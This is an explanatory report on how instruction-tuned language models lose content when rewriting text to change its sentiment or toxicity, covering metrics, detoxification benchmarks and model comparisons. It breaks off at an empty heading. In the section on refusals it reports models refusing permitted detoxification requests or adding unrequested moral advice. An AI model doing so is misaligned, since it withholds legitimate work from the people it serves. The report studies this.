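# Content loss when instruction-tuned models rewrite text to change its sentiment or toxicity

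## Rewriting tasks and how they are scored

In a rewriting task, a person asks a language model to change one property, or attribute, of a text and otherwise keep its meaning. The attribute could be formality, politeness or reading level, but much of the research concerns sentiment and toxicity. Sentiment transfer turns a negative opinion into a positive one or the reverse. Detoxification removes the toxicity from a text but keeps its point, which would give online platforms an alternative to blocking the message. Researchers call both tasks "text style transfer", but changing sentiment also changes meaning, so *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) uses the term "style and attribute transfer".

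The content of a text is everything it says that does not have to change to meet the rewriting request. Content preservation is how much of that content the rewrite keeps. Instruction-tuned models usually change the sentiment or toxicity as requested, but they preserve content less reliably.

### Three kinds of content error

Two invented sentences show what can go wrong.

| | Restaurant review, negative to positive | Comment, toxic to non-toxic |
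|---|---|---|
| Source | The pasta was cold and our waiter, Luca, forgot the wine. | The bus service is crap: 20 minutes late again, and nobody at the depot answers the phone. |
| Faithful rewrite | The pasta was hot and our waiter, Luca, remembered the wine. | The bus service is poor: 20 minutes late again, and nobody at the depot answers the phone. |
| Content deleted | The pasta was hot. | The bus service is poor. |
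| Content substituted | The pizza was hot and our waiter, Luca, remembered the wine. | The bus service is poor: 20 minutes late again, and nobody at the depot answers emails. |
| Content added | The pasta was hot and our waiter, Luca, remembered the wine and brought us a free dessert. | The bus service is poor: 20 minutes late again, and nobody at the depot answers the phone. Please be patient with the drivers. |

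All six faulty rewrites change the attribute as requested, so someone who checked only for positive opinion or clean language would pass them all.

The division into deletion, substitution and insertion comes from research on text simplification. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to grade each sentence pair separately for each kind of error, since one rewrite can contain several. A grade of 0 meant no change or a trivial one, 1 meant a real change that preserved the main idea, and 2 meant a change that lost the main idea. Gibberish had its own label. Using terms from information retrieval, they also described deletion as lowering recall, the share of the source's information that survives, and insertion as lowering precision, the share of the rewrite's information that the source supports.

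Pauli and colleagues applied the same categories to sentiment and toxicity, deliberately inserting errors to build a test set. In one source headline, the president of China lunches with the Brazilian president. In the faulty positive version, China's president enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady. In the version they wrote as faithful, the two "strengthen important ties over lunch", although the source contains nothing about strengthening ties. Deciding whether a rewrite only makes a text more positive or also adds content is evidently a matter of judgement.

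### The task as a formal definition

Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, put the task into symbols. They ran a competition in which research teams detoxified the same sentences in nine languages; PAN is a series of such competitions at the CLEF evaluation conference. In their definition, a rewriting system is a function that takes a source style $s_{src}$, a target style $s_{tgt}$ and an input text $d_{src}$, and returns an output text $d_{tgt}$ that meets three conditions:

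$$\sigma(d_{src}) \neq \sigma(d_{tgt}), \quad \sigma(d_{tgt}) = s_{tgt}$$

$$\delta(d_{src}, d_{tgt}) \geq t_\delta$$

$$\psi(d_{tgt}) \geq t_\psi$$

Here σ is a classifier that assigns a style to a text, δ measures how similar two texts are in content, and ψ estimates fluency. The first line requires the attribute to change to the right value. The other two require content similarity and fluency to reach the thresholds $t_\delta$ and $t_\psi$.

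The definition doesn't set a value for either threshold. Content need only be preserved "as much as required for the task", so each experimenter decides how much loss to allow. The competition's automatic ranking multiplied three scores together instead of using cut-offs.

The organisers of the 2024 competition defined toxicity fairly narrowly. They chose messages with vulgar or profane wording and left out hateful texts that directly insult people or groups. Human writers then produced a non-toxic version of each message, called a reference. For the English data, known as ParaDetox, one group of crowd workers wrote the rewrites, and further checks tested whether each rewrite kept the original meaning and whether it was still offensive. Workers could skip a text they saw no way to detoxify, because some inputs have no faithful rewrite. For the following year's competition, Dementieva, Protasov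 and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, told annotators to rephrase wherever possible and to delete toxic words only as a last resort.

Sentiment researchers mostly work with reviews from Yelp, Amazon and the film site IMDb, sorted into positive and negative. These collections are large, but most of the sentences have no human-written reference. Where references exist, they differ. *Text Style Transfer* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) includes four human rewrites of "Everything is fresh and so delicious!", and one of them, "Everything was so stale", has no counterpart for "delicious".

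### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. When a user types a request, the model may treat it as the opening of a document and continue writing, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates with a small open model. Developers change this behaviour through instruction tuning, in which they train the base model further on instructions paired with target responses.

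Preference training often follows, using items that each contain a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to human rankings of responses, then adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. *Position* (2025) groups all models with any such later training as "instruct" models, and "instruction-tuned" has the same broad sense here.

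Experimenters have several ways to make either kind of model rewrite text. Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024) compared three in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* Zero-shot prompting gives the model only the request, few-shot prompting adds some solved examples, and fine-tuning trains the model on the rewriting task itself. They fine-tuned only base models, using 400 pairs of sentences.

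### Measuring attribute, content and fluency

**Attribute accuracy** is the share of rewrites that a classifier, trained on labeled texts, assigns to the target attribute. Papers abbreviate it as ACC or STA, for style transfer accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues report that their own classifiers were right 93.4% of the time for English sentiment and 94.8% for English toxicity, but only 70.9% for Hindi toxicity. Some evaluations use a probability instead of a yes-or-no decision. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) describes the PAN 2024 setup, in which a rewrite's score is the probability that the classifier gives to the non-toxic class.

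**BLEU**, a score from machine translation, measures content preservation by shared wording. For each sequence length, usually one to four words, it calculates the share of the rewrite's word sequences that also occur in a comparison text. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and lowers the result if the rewrite is too short. For example, when the faithful review rewrite in the table is compared with its source, 9 of its 11 words occur in the source, as do 6 of its 10 two-word sequences, 3 of its 9 three-word sequences and 1 of its 8 four-word sequences. This gives a BLEU of about 0.38, or 38 on the scale of 0 to 100 that most papers use.

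What BLEU measures depends on the comparison text. Translation researchers compare output with a reference, and some rewriting papers do the same. *RT-SFT* (2026), for example, uses reference BLEU for several rewriting tasks, including ParaDetox. Where no reference exists, experimenters compare the rewrite with the original text, so BLEU measures similarity to the source.

**Cosine similarity** compares meaning where BLEU compares wording. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings u and v, the score is

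$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the source and the rewrite equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, so a system that copies its input word for word scores 1. Mukherjee and colleagues and both PAN competitions compute the embeddings with LaBSE, a multilingual encoder.

**Fluency** has the least settled definition. Older papers often used perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a sentence's wording. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) replaced it with a classifier trained on human judgements of whether sentences are grammatical. The PAN 2024 organisers used chrF, which counts the character sequences that a rewrite shares with the human reference. A rewrite therefore also gets a higher "fluency"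 score for resembling that particular reference, including its content.

Researchers check automatic scores against **human ratings**. At PAN 2024, crowd workers compared rewrites with their sources for 100 source sentences in each language. They picked the more offensive of the two texts, answered yes or no to whether both had the same meaning, and rated each text for correctness. The final ranking of the teams was based on their answers. Mukherjee and colleagues had people rate 50 outputs per system on five-point scales. They also gave the same task to GPT-4, using it as a model judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to rate rewrites.

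### The joint score

A system can do well on one measure by failing on another, so many papers combine them. Krishna and colleagues proposed the joint score, J. For a test set of n sentences,

$$J = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{ACC}_i \cdot \mathrm{SIM}_i \cdot \mathrm{FL}_i$$

where the three factors are the attribute, content and fluency scores of the i-th rewrite, each between 0 and 1. The order of operations is the important part. Suppose a system handles two sentences. It copies the first unchanged (attribute 0, content 1) and answers the second with an unrelated sentence in the target style (attribute 1, content 0). Averaged over the test set, it has 0.5 on both measures and looks mediocre. Multiplied sentence by sentence, it has a J of 0, which is what it deserves.

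Krishna and colleagues tested such a system on a formality benchmark. When they averaged each metric first and then combined the averages, it scored 58.9, slightly above two published systems at 58.7 and 58.5. On J, it scored 7.3, while the published systems scored 20.0 and 18.6.

Later users kept the formula and changed what goes into it, so values of J from different papers are rarely comparable.

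| Version of J | Attribute factor | Content factor | Fluency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | 1 if the classifier assigns the target style, otherwise 0 | Embedding similarity | 1 if a classifier accepts the sentence as grammatical, otherwise 0 |
| PAN 2024 | Probability that the rewrite is non-toxic | Cosine similarity with the source | chrF against the reference |
| PAN 2025 | 0 if more toxic than the source, 1 if less toxic than the reference | Weighted cosine similarity with source and reference | XCOMET, a neural translation metric that uses source, rewrite and reference |

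*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a paper on one of the competing systems, lists the weights in the 2025 content factor as 0.4 for the source and 0.6 for the reference.

Some papers use an arithmetic mean instead of a product. Mukherjee and colleagues describe theirs as the mean of attribute accuracy and cosine similarity, but their printed averages also include source BLEU. With a mean, a rewrite that scores zero on one measure can still score above zero overall, which is one of several ways the scores can mislead.

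### The trade between attribute and content

Systems with higher attribute accuracy often preserve less of the content. A system that simply copied its input would have perfect similarity to the source but would change the attribute in almost no cases. Mukherjee and colleagues tested models on English detoxification with zero-shot prompts. BLOOM-7B, a base model, left most of the toxicity in place, with 8.6% attribute accuracy and a cosine similarity of 76.1 (out of 100). ChatGLM2-6B, a chat model, reached 96.2% accuracy, but its similarity was 47.6.

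The pattern is only a tendency. Pauli and colleagues correlated human ratings of attribute change with human ratings of content preservation in five existing datasets. The correlation was negative on the sentiment dataset, at −0.34, but positive on the other four, which covered formality, simplification and the tone of arguments, where it ranged from 0.10 to 0.71. The researchers suggest that there are two opposing effects. A large change of attribute can put content at risk, but a good rewrite tends to be good in every respect. GPT-3.5 is an example of the second effect in the detoxification test, where it had an accuracy of 99.2% and a similarity of 73.9, barely below the similarity of the model that changed almost nothing.

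## When changing sentiment or toxicity must change the content

Some rewrites leave the message intact. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (Toshevska and Gievska, 2021) illustrates politeness with "Send me the data" and "Could you please send me the data?", which ask for the same thing. Sentiment is harder to change on its own because it is often part of what a review asserts. The complaint "The soup was cold" has no positive version that keeps the fact. "The soup was hot" reverses it, and "The soup was refreshingly cold" implies that the soup was meant to be served cold.

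A change is unavoidable if no rewrite could achieve the requested sentiment or toxicity without it; any other change is avoidable. For example, a positive rewrite of the review "The soup was cold, but it came within ten minutes" has to change the soup's temperature but can keep the ten minutes. Under the definition of content used so far, only the ten minutes count as content here. Similarity scores compare whole sentences, so they also reflect the change in temperature.

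One rewrite can mix forced and needless changes. In Toshevska and Gievska's example of sentiment transfer, "Great food, but horrible staff and very rude workers!" becomes "Great food, awesome staff, very personable and very efficient atmosphere!" The description of the staff had to become positive, but the rewrite also added efficiency, which isn't in the source. Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) show a more extreme case in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*. Their model turned an annoyed post about getting a speeding ticket 50 feet from work into a relaxed one about a haircut and a cold foot massage. Few people are relaxed about a speeding ticket, so the model had to remove the ticket, but it could have kept the trip to work.

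How much content has to change depends on the request. Toshevska and Gievska suggest treating a change of emotional content as an adjustment of tone, for instance to make a message less severe. Toning down "The soup was disgustingly cold" keeps the claim that the soup was cold. Sentiment benchmarks usually require a full reversal, so more of the content has to change. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey, classifies some attributes as "on the fence between content and style" because changing them causes substantial content loss. It still includes them, since researchers have used them for style transfer.

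### Toxic comments with no faithful rewrite

Swearing often adds little to a message. "The bus service is crap" can be rewritten as "The bus service is poor" without losing the main point. But an insult may be the whole message, and removing the insult from "You are an idiot" leaves no content to preserve.

People who build detoxification datasets need toxic texts that can be rewritten without changing their content, so they reject those that can't. The rejects give a rough idea of how common such texts are. The Hindi figures below come from Dementieva and colleagues' account of the 2024 PAN competition, and the Japanese and French figures come from their account of the 2025 competition.

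| Language | Candidates | Share that passed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2,328 offensive or profane posts | 1,007 posts (43%) | A researcher on toxic speech |
| Japanese | 3,488 sentences, preselected by keyword | 600 sentences (17%) | A native speaker |
| French, toxic | Sentences scoring 50 to 74 out of 100 on a toxicity classifier | About 78% | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
| French, highly toxic | Sentences scoring 75 or more | About 50% | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |

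None of these shares exactly measures how many toxic sentences are impossible to detoxify. The Hindi team also removed duplicates and posts of fewer than five words, so fewer than 57% of the posts were impossible to detoxify. The Japanese annotator skipped some sentences because they were not toxic. But most of the 2,888 rejects were toxic from beginning to end, so at least 41% of all the sentences considered had no non-toxic content to keep. The organisers attribute this to the source, a fully anonymous discussion forum. The French figures are based on a model's prediction of whether a rewrite was possible, made before any person had tried to write one. The two French groups can still be compared because they went through the same filter, and sentences in the more toxic group were less likely to pass.

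Because of this selection, the test sets contain only inputs for which somebody found an acceptable rewrite, so a large loss of content on them is probably avoidable. A platform that tried to detoxify every abusive comment would also meet many inputs that have no acceptable rewrite, which these benchmarks don't cover. The French team had a model judge compare the 600 human rewrites with their sources. Even in this selected set, it rated 24.3% of the rewrites as less emotionally intense and another 3.3% as preserving the content only partly or not at all.

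### The trade-off in early systems

Researchers described the trade-off between attribute and content years before instruction-tuned models existed. In *Style Transfer in Text*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to turn scientific paper titles into news headlines and back, and to reverse the sentiment of Amazon reviews. They measured the attribute with a classifier. They measured content with cosine similarity, after removing sentiment words from the reviews. In every model and on both tasks, the settings that changed the attribute more often also preserved less content.

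On the titles, preserving more content meant fewer successful transfers. One model represented each style as a list of numbers. When Fu and colleagues lengthened that list from 32 to 128 numbers, with the smallest encoder, content similarity rose from 0.897 to 0.944, but the share of successful transfers fell from 59% to 28%. The evidence on sentiment is weaker because the review classifier was right only 84.8% of the time, and randomly paired reviews already had a similarity of 0.863, which left little room for differences between models.

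Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, found the same trend on Yelp. They ran three systems at several settings each, and in all three, stronger sentiment changes came with greater content loss and less natural sentences. They also collected the human ratings from which Pauli and colleagues report a correlation of −0.34 between attribute change and content preservation. Because people gave the ratings, a flawed similarity formula cannot explain the negative correlation. The correlation is modest, accounting for about 12% of the variation in the ratings.

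Much of the early loss was avoidable. One reviewer in Mir and colleagues' data would not recommend a place until its management worked on friendliness and communication with residents. A system rewrote this as "highly recommend this place while living in tempe and management". Making the review positive did not require adding Tempe, a city in Arizona.

Experimenters can mask sentiment words before comparing texts to see how far the loss extends beyond those words. Mukherjee, Kasner and Dušek (2023) did this in *Balancing the Style-Content Trade-Off in Sentiment Transfer Using Polarity-Aware Denoising*, for many variants of one system on Amazon reviews. Of two variants, the one that changed the text more had higher attribute accuracy (85.2% against 58.7%) but lower ordinary similarity to the source (0.441 against 0.570). Its similarity was still lower with sentiment words masked (0.646 against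 0.727), so it had changed other words too. Some of those changes may have been unavoidable, because a word like "cold" can carry a complaint without appearing in a list of sentiment words.

### Trying to separate attribute from content

Many early systems tried to escape the trade-off by splitting a sentence into two parts inside the model. An encoder e turns the source x into a list of numbers z, and a decoder d writes the new sentence from z and the target attribute $\tilde{y}$:

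$$z = e(x), \qquad \tilde{x} = d(z, \tilde{y})$$

If z held all of the content and none of the sentiment, the decoder could supply the new sentiment without changing anything else. Fu and colleagues pursued this with adversarial training. They train a classifier to predict the source's attribute from z, and they train the encoder to make that classifier as uncertain as possible. At the same time, they train the decoder to reconstruct sentences from z, which should keep the content in z.

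Subramanian and colleagues tested whether adversarial training removes sentiment from the encoder's representations. As they increased the weight of the adversarial loss, the accuracy of the system's own classifier fell from 89% to 52%, close to chance (50%). But when they trained a new classifier on the finished representations, it recovered the sentiment 85% of the time at the highest weight, compared with 94% without adversarial training. The encoder had learned to fool the classifier it was trained against, but its representations still contained most of the sentiment information.

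If z contained every fact in a review, anyone who could decode it would learn that the soup was cold and could infer that the reviewer was unhappy. Perfect separation would therefore require the encoder to discard any facts that hint at the sentiment, including the ones that make a review negative.

In *Style versus Content*, Jafaritazehjani, Lecorvé and colleagues (2020) argue from experiments that sentiment and content cannot be fully separated. They trained five variants of an encoder-decoder system on Yelp reviews, then trained a classifier on each variant's encoded representation of the text (z). The classifiers identified the source's sentiment with 91.9% to 99.97% accuracy. The variant with the least recoverable sentiment also preserved the least content, with a similarity of 0.860 against 0.925 for the basic system. The researchers conclude that removing sentiment during encoding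 unintentionally removes content too.

However, another modification of the basic system in their comparison made the sentiment slightly harder to recover and also raised content similarity slightly, to 0.930. Results from five small networks with different designs cannot show that separating sentiment from content is impossible for every model, and Jafaritazehjani and colleagues limit part of their conclusion to systems like theirs. Mukherjee, Kasner and Dušek cite a theoretical result that separation is impossible without built-in assumptions or some form of supervision. Labels for positive and negative reviews are a form of supervision, so this result does not rule out separation for sentiment. The cold soup example is a better argument because it depends on what the sentence means and so applies to any model.

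Sorting words into those that carry the sentiment and those that carry the content has the same difficulty as sorting the numbers in a hidden representation. *Rethinking Sentiment Style Transfer* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses grammatical analysis and a sentiment dictionary to divide each review into words that depend on the attribute and words that do not. For a complaint that a store looks like a dump and "management needs to change", the list of words to keep includes "needs" and "change", even though those words express the criticism. The human-written positive version calls the management "top notch" and uses neither word. The method works better on "bad food, slow service and rude managers", where it keeps the food, the service and the managers and marks "bad" and "rude" for replacement, but it leaves "slow" out of both lists.

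Models can change sentiment well without separating it from content. Subramanian and colleagues dropped the adversarial training meant to remove sentiment from the model's representation and used back-translation, training the model to recover original sentences from its own rewrites. On full-length Yelp reviews, this model reached 87% attribute accuracy and a BLEU of 54.5 against the source. When they added adversarial training back, accuracy was 86% and BLEU fell to 45.5, so in their system it reduced content preservation without improving accuracy.

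### The frontier of achievable scores

Whether a model's content loss is unavoidable depends on what other models can achieve. A model is on the frontier if no achievable system does at least as well on both attribute accuracy and content preservation and better on one of them. Such a model can preserve more content only by changing the attribute less often. A model below the frontier loses content unnecessarily, because another system could preserve more without losing accuracy.

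Subramanian and colleagues ran their model at three settings on short Yelp sentences and compared it with earlier systems, including Fu and colleagues' multi-decoder model and DeleteAndRetrieve. DeleteAndRetrieve removes sentiment words and builds a new sentence using retrieved examples.

| System | Attribute accuracy | BLEU against human rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues, setting 1 | 87% | 14.6 |
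| Subramanian and colleagues, setting 2 | 85% | 24.2 |
| Subramanian and colleagues, setting 3 | 74% | 31.2 |
| DeleteAndRetrieve | 79% | 16.0 |
| Fu and colleagues' multi-decoder model | 52% | 11.3 |
| Source copied unchanged | 13% | 30.6 |

None of the three settings beats another on both accuracy and BLEU, so moving between them improves one and worsens the other. Lowering accuracy from 87% to 85% gains 9.6 points of BLEU, but lowering it further to 74% gains only 7 more. DeleteAndRetrieve and the multi-decoder model score below setting 2 on both measures, so at least part of their loss was avoidable.

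Nobody knows the best possible trade-off between changing sentiment or toxicity and preserving content. An experiment can show that a model falls short of this limit by finding a better system, but it can't rule out that a better one will appear later. Subramanian and colleagues' model had room to improve, because human rewrites scored higher on both measures. Raters gave the human rewrites 4.01 out of 5 for content, compared with 3.67 for the model's, and recognised the intended sentiment in 81% of the human rewrites and 70% of the model's. The human rewrites may have scored about a point below the maximum for content because some change is unavoidable, but careless writers or strict raters could also explain the gap.

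Comparing models by a single pair of scores can be misleading. According to Yu and colleagues, when one model has better accuracy and another writes more natural sentences, the two may suit different purposes or one may be better throughout, and distinguishing these cases requires results at several settings. Two of the three systems Mir and colleagues tested had similar curves across settings, but could look very different if an experimenter picked the right setting for each. Their ideal system would keep its content score high however strongly it changed the attribute, provided that the score ignored sentiment words. They expect the best possible curve to vary by dataset, because the words that carry the attribute are easier to distinguish from other words in some datasets than in others.

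The same comparison works for instruction-tuned models. In Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek's English detoxification test, GPT-3.5 had higher attribute accuracy than ChatGLM2-6B, and its similarity to the source was 26 points higher. At least that much of ChatGLM2-6B's content loss was therefore avoidable.

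## Base, instruction-tuned and fine-tuned models compared

The most direct way to test whether instruction tuning makes models lose more content is to have a base model and its tuned version rewrite the same sentences. Mukherjee and colleagues did this in 2024 with models of roughly half a billion to 30 billion parameters, which newer models have long since replaced. Tuning usually raised attribute accuracy. Some tuned models preserved less content than their base versions, and one preserved slightly more.

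### Test sentences, prompts and training

For each task and language, the researchers had 1,000 sentences, each paired with a rewrite in the opposite style. They used 500 pairs for testing, 400 for fine-tuning and 100 for development. The sentiment data covered English, Hindi and Bengali, and the toxicity data covered English and Hindi. Each sentiment score averages the results for positive-to-negative and negative-to-positive rewrites, so a model that gave the same positive answer to every input would have an accuracy of about 50%.

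The few-shot prompt for sentiment described the task as changing the sentiment "while keeping non-sentiment-related content unchanged", and the one for detoxification likewise required the general meaning to stay the same. Four solved examples followed, some of which preserved the content only loosely. In one, "bland plum sauce" became "spicy plum sauce". In another, a man who patiently waited for a woman's answer became a man who hung up on her. A model that imitated these examples closely would learn to change some of the content.

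The researchers fine-tuned the models for five passes through the 400 pairs, using a parameter-efficient method that trains a small number of weights instead of the whole model. They write that they fine-tuned only base models, but their results also include fine-tuned versions of BLOOMz and ChatGLM2, which had already been instruction-tuned.

### The effect of instruction tuning

These are the English results for models prompted without examples. Similarity is the cosine similarity described earlier, multiplied by 100.

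| Model | Type | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: similarity | Toxicity: accuracy | Toxicity: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B | Base | 37.8 | 77.4 | 8.6 | 76.1 |
| BLOOMz-7B | Tuned from BLOOM | 26.0 | 40.3 | 14.2 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Base | 63.1 | 75.5 | 20.6 | 74.7 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | Tuned from Llama-2 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Base | 76.9 | 80.4 | 25.4 | 73.1 |
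| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Tuned from Llama-3 | 92.2 | 69.3 | refused | refused |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Tuned | 80.8 | 65.8 | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | Tuned | 85.0 | 71.4 | 96.8 | 54.6 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Tuned | 86.3 | 64.4 | 96.2 | 47.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Tuned | 93.4 | 81.4 | 99.2 | 73.9 |

In detoxification, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 62 points higher than the base model on accuracy and 4 points lower on similarity. Most users would accept that trade-off, since the base model left about four in five sentences toxic. On sentiment, the chat version was better on both measures. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models had similar results on sentiment, with accuracy rising from 69.7 to 92.2 and similarity barely changing, from 77.4 to 77.2.

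On the same task, the tuned version of Llama-3 gained 15 points of sentiment accuracy but lost 11 points of similarity. The effect of tuning on content can therefore change between generations of the same model family, as it did from Llama-2 to Llama-3.

BLOOMz, a version of BLOOM tuned on a large mixture of language tasks, fits neither pattern because it did worse than BLOOM on both measures in the sentiment task. Instruction tuning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will follow an instruction to change a text's sentiment.

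In detoxification, Zephyr and ChatGLM2 had the highest accuracies after GPT-3.5 but the two lowest similarities. The study didn't include a base version of either model, so it can't show how much of the content loss came from tuning. Zephyr can be compared with Mistral-7B-Instruct, though, because both were tuned from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model. Zephyr scored 7 points higher on accuracy and 17 points lower on similarity in detoxification, but higher on both in the sentiment task. Different ways of tuning the same kind of base model can therefore produce quite different rewriters, and the model that preserves content better in one task may do worse in the other.

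Base models can lose content too. OPT-6.7B, a base model from Meta, had 83.0% accuracy in detoxification but a similarity of 27.4 and a BLEU of 0.7, which means its outputs shared almost no wording with the comparison text. Any inoffensive sentence passes a toxicity classifier, even if it is unrelated to the input.

The results in the other two languages are similarly mixed. On Hindi sentiment, the chat version of Llama-2-7B gained 21 points of accuracy over its base model and lost about 1 point of similarity, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 5 points of accuracy and lost 23 of similarity. On Bengali sentiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was worse than its base model on both measures, with 50.1% accuracy against 58.4% and a similarity of 64.6 against 76.2.

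### The effect of examples and fine-tuning

The next table shows English detoxification results under the three set-ups, with accuracy before the slash and similarity after it. A dash means the researchers did not fine-tune the model.

| Model | No examples | Four examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2 / 73.9 | 96.6 / 77.2 | – |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 96.2 / 47.6 | 89.2 / 64.9 | 90.0 / 74.0 |
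| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89.4 / 72.1 | 92.2 / 74.5 | – |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 82.8 / 70.4 | 78.8 / 62.6 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.6 / 74.7 | 46.8 / 61.1 | 92.4 / 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.4 / 73.1 | 40.2 / 74.4 | 96.8 / 76.9 |
| BLOOM-7B | 8.6 / 76.1 | 22.4 / 77.1 | 92.4 / 75.8 |

Adding examples made GPT-3.5 more conservative. Its accuracy fell by 2.6 points, while its similarity rose by 3.3 points and its BLEU rose from 30.1 to 38.6. GPT-4's ratings of GPT-3.5 shifted in the same way, rising from 4.38 to 4.72 out of 5 for content and falling from 4.26 to 4.02 for attribute change. ChatGLM2 changed in the same direction, but by much more. Mistral improved on both measures and the chat version of Llama-2 got worse on both, so adding examples does not reliably help.

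Fine-tuning was more dependable. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned eight models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, their similarity scores in English detoxification ranged from 27.4 to 76.1 and their accuracies from 8.6% to 96.2%. Afterwards, similarity ranged from 73.8 to 76.9 and accuracy from 87.6% to 96.8%. OPT-6.7B, whose output had mostly been unrelated to its input, reached a similarity of 76.7 and an accuracy of 95.8%.

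Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B also beat the chat version of the same model on both measures, so fine-tuning on 400 sentence pairs preserved content better than general-purpose tuning on this task. The result was closer on sentiment, where the fine-tuned model had a similarity of 81.2 against the chat version's 78.0 but was 1 point less accurate. GPT-3.5, a strong instruction-tuned model, roughly matched the best fine-tuned models on both tasks with four examples and no task-specific training.

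### Refusals and extra text

Similarity can be low because the rewrite is bad, because the output contains no rewrite, or because other text surrounds a good rewrite.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the clearest case of the first problem. It refused to detoxify, typically replying that it could not work on a sentence with sexual content. Mukherjee and colleagues report neither its refusal rate nor its detoxification scores, so the newest open tuned model in their study is missing from the task where tuning mattered most. They also group it with the models that preserve content but are less accurate, although their sentiment figures show high accuracy and low similarity. The figures are probably right, since they match the average printed beside them.

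Other models may have refused some requests without leaving a visible gap in the results. A polite refusal would usually count as non-toxic, so it would raise accuracy and lower similarity, just as a rewrite that changes too much does. If refusals had a similarity of 20 to their sources and proper rewrites averaged 75, refusing 8% of requests would lower a model's average similarity by 4.4 points, slightly more than the difference between Llama-2-7B and its chat version.

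Refusals remain common in more recent models. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine instruction-tuned models to detoxify English text and preserve its meaning. On ParaDetox, refusal rates ranged from 3.7% for Mixtral to 20.1% for Gemma 3 27B. Llama-3.1 8B, the successor to the model that refused in the 2024 study, was one of the nine, so its rate was at most 20.1%. On HateXplain, which refers to social groups much more often, Mixtral had the highest rate, at 32.5%. These rates include partial refusals, in which the model rewrites the text but adds moral advice. Im and colleagues used a model judge, Phi-4, to identify refusals, and its judgments agreed moderately to strongly with those of human annotators.

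Chat models also tend to introduce their answers, and Mukherjee and colleagues describe no step for removing such introductions. Even a short one matters to BLEU. The faithful restaurant review from the start of this report had a BLEU of 0.38 against its source. If a model put "Here is the positive version:" in front of the same rewrite, the five extra words would match nothing new in the source, and the score would fall to

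$$\left(\tfrac{9}{16} \cdot \tfrac{6}{15} \cdot \tfrac{3}{14} \cdot \tfrac{1}{13}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.25$$

although the review itself had not changed. Examples show a model the bare format that the experimenter wants, so part of ChatGLM2's 17-point gain in similarity may come from dropping extra text and not from better rewriting. For the same reason, its large gap to GPT-3.5 may overstate how much content it lost.

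Some scores suggest that the output barely depended on the input. With examples, the base model Llama-30B had 51.3% accuracy on English sentiment, a similarity of 19.8 and a BLEU of 0.0. Empty or repetitive output would also produce accuracy near 50% when the two directions are averaged. Llama-2-13B had a similarity of 24.8 on English sentiment but 78.4 on Hindi sentiment, an unlikely result for a model trained mostly on English. A fault in the prompt format, or in how the experimenters extracted the answers, would explain this gap better than an inability to preserve English content.

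### What the similarity scores compare

According to the paper, BLEU and cosine similarity compare each output with its source. Some of the figures seem inconsistent with this. An unchanged copy would score 100 on both measures, and BLOOM-7B left 91% of the English sentences toxic, yet its similarity was 76.1 and its BLEU 39.0. In Hindi detoxification, the original Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters scored almost the same, with similarities of 79.7, 79.9 and 79.6 and BLEU scores of 42.4, 42.5 and 42.3.

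Extra text after the rewrite could lower these scores, but three models would be unlikely to add text that lowered them by nearly the same amount. The models may instead have mostly copied their input, and the scores may actually measure similarity to the human-written references. Every copy of a sentence is equally similar to its reference, which would explain why the models' scores are so close. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

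If similarity was measured against reference rewrites, a score of about 77 in English detoxification is roughly what copying the input would get, and the fine-tuned models have an advantage because they trained on rewrites by the same kind of writer. Differences of 3 or 4 points would then be weak evidence of lost content. A score as low as ChatGLM2's would still indicate a problem in either the rewrite or the text around it.

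The classifier is a further problem with the Hindi results. The three Llama models had accuracies of about 53%, so if they did mostly copy, the classifier must have labelled about half of the toxic originals as clean. This is plausible, since it was right only 70.9% of the time.

The researchers' printed average includes BLEU, but the average they define in the text does not, and this difference can change which model ranks higher. In English detoxification without examples, ChatGLM2, which rewrites nearly everything loosely, beats the base model Falcon-7B, which leaves half of the toxicity in place, by 71.9 to 60.9 under the definition in the text. With BLEU included, Falcon-7B leads by 53.3 to 50.4.

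### The human ratings

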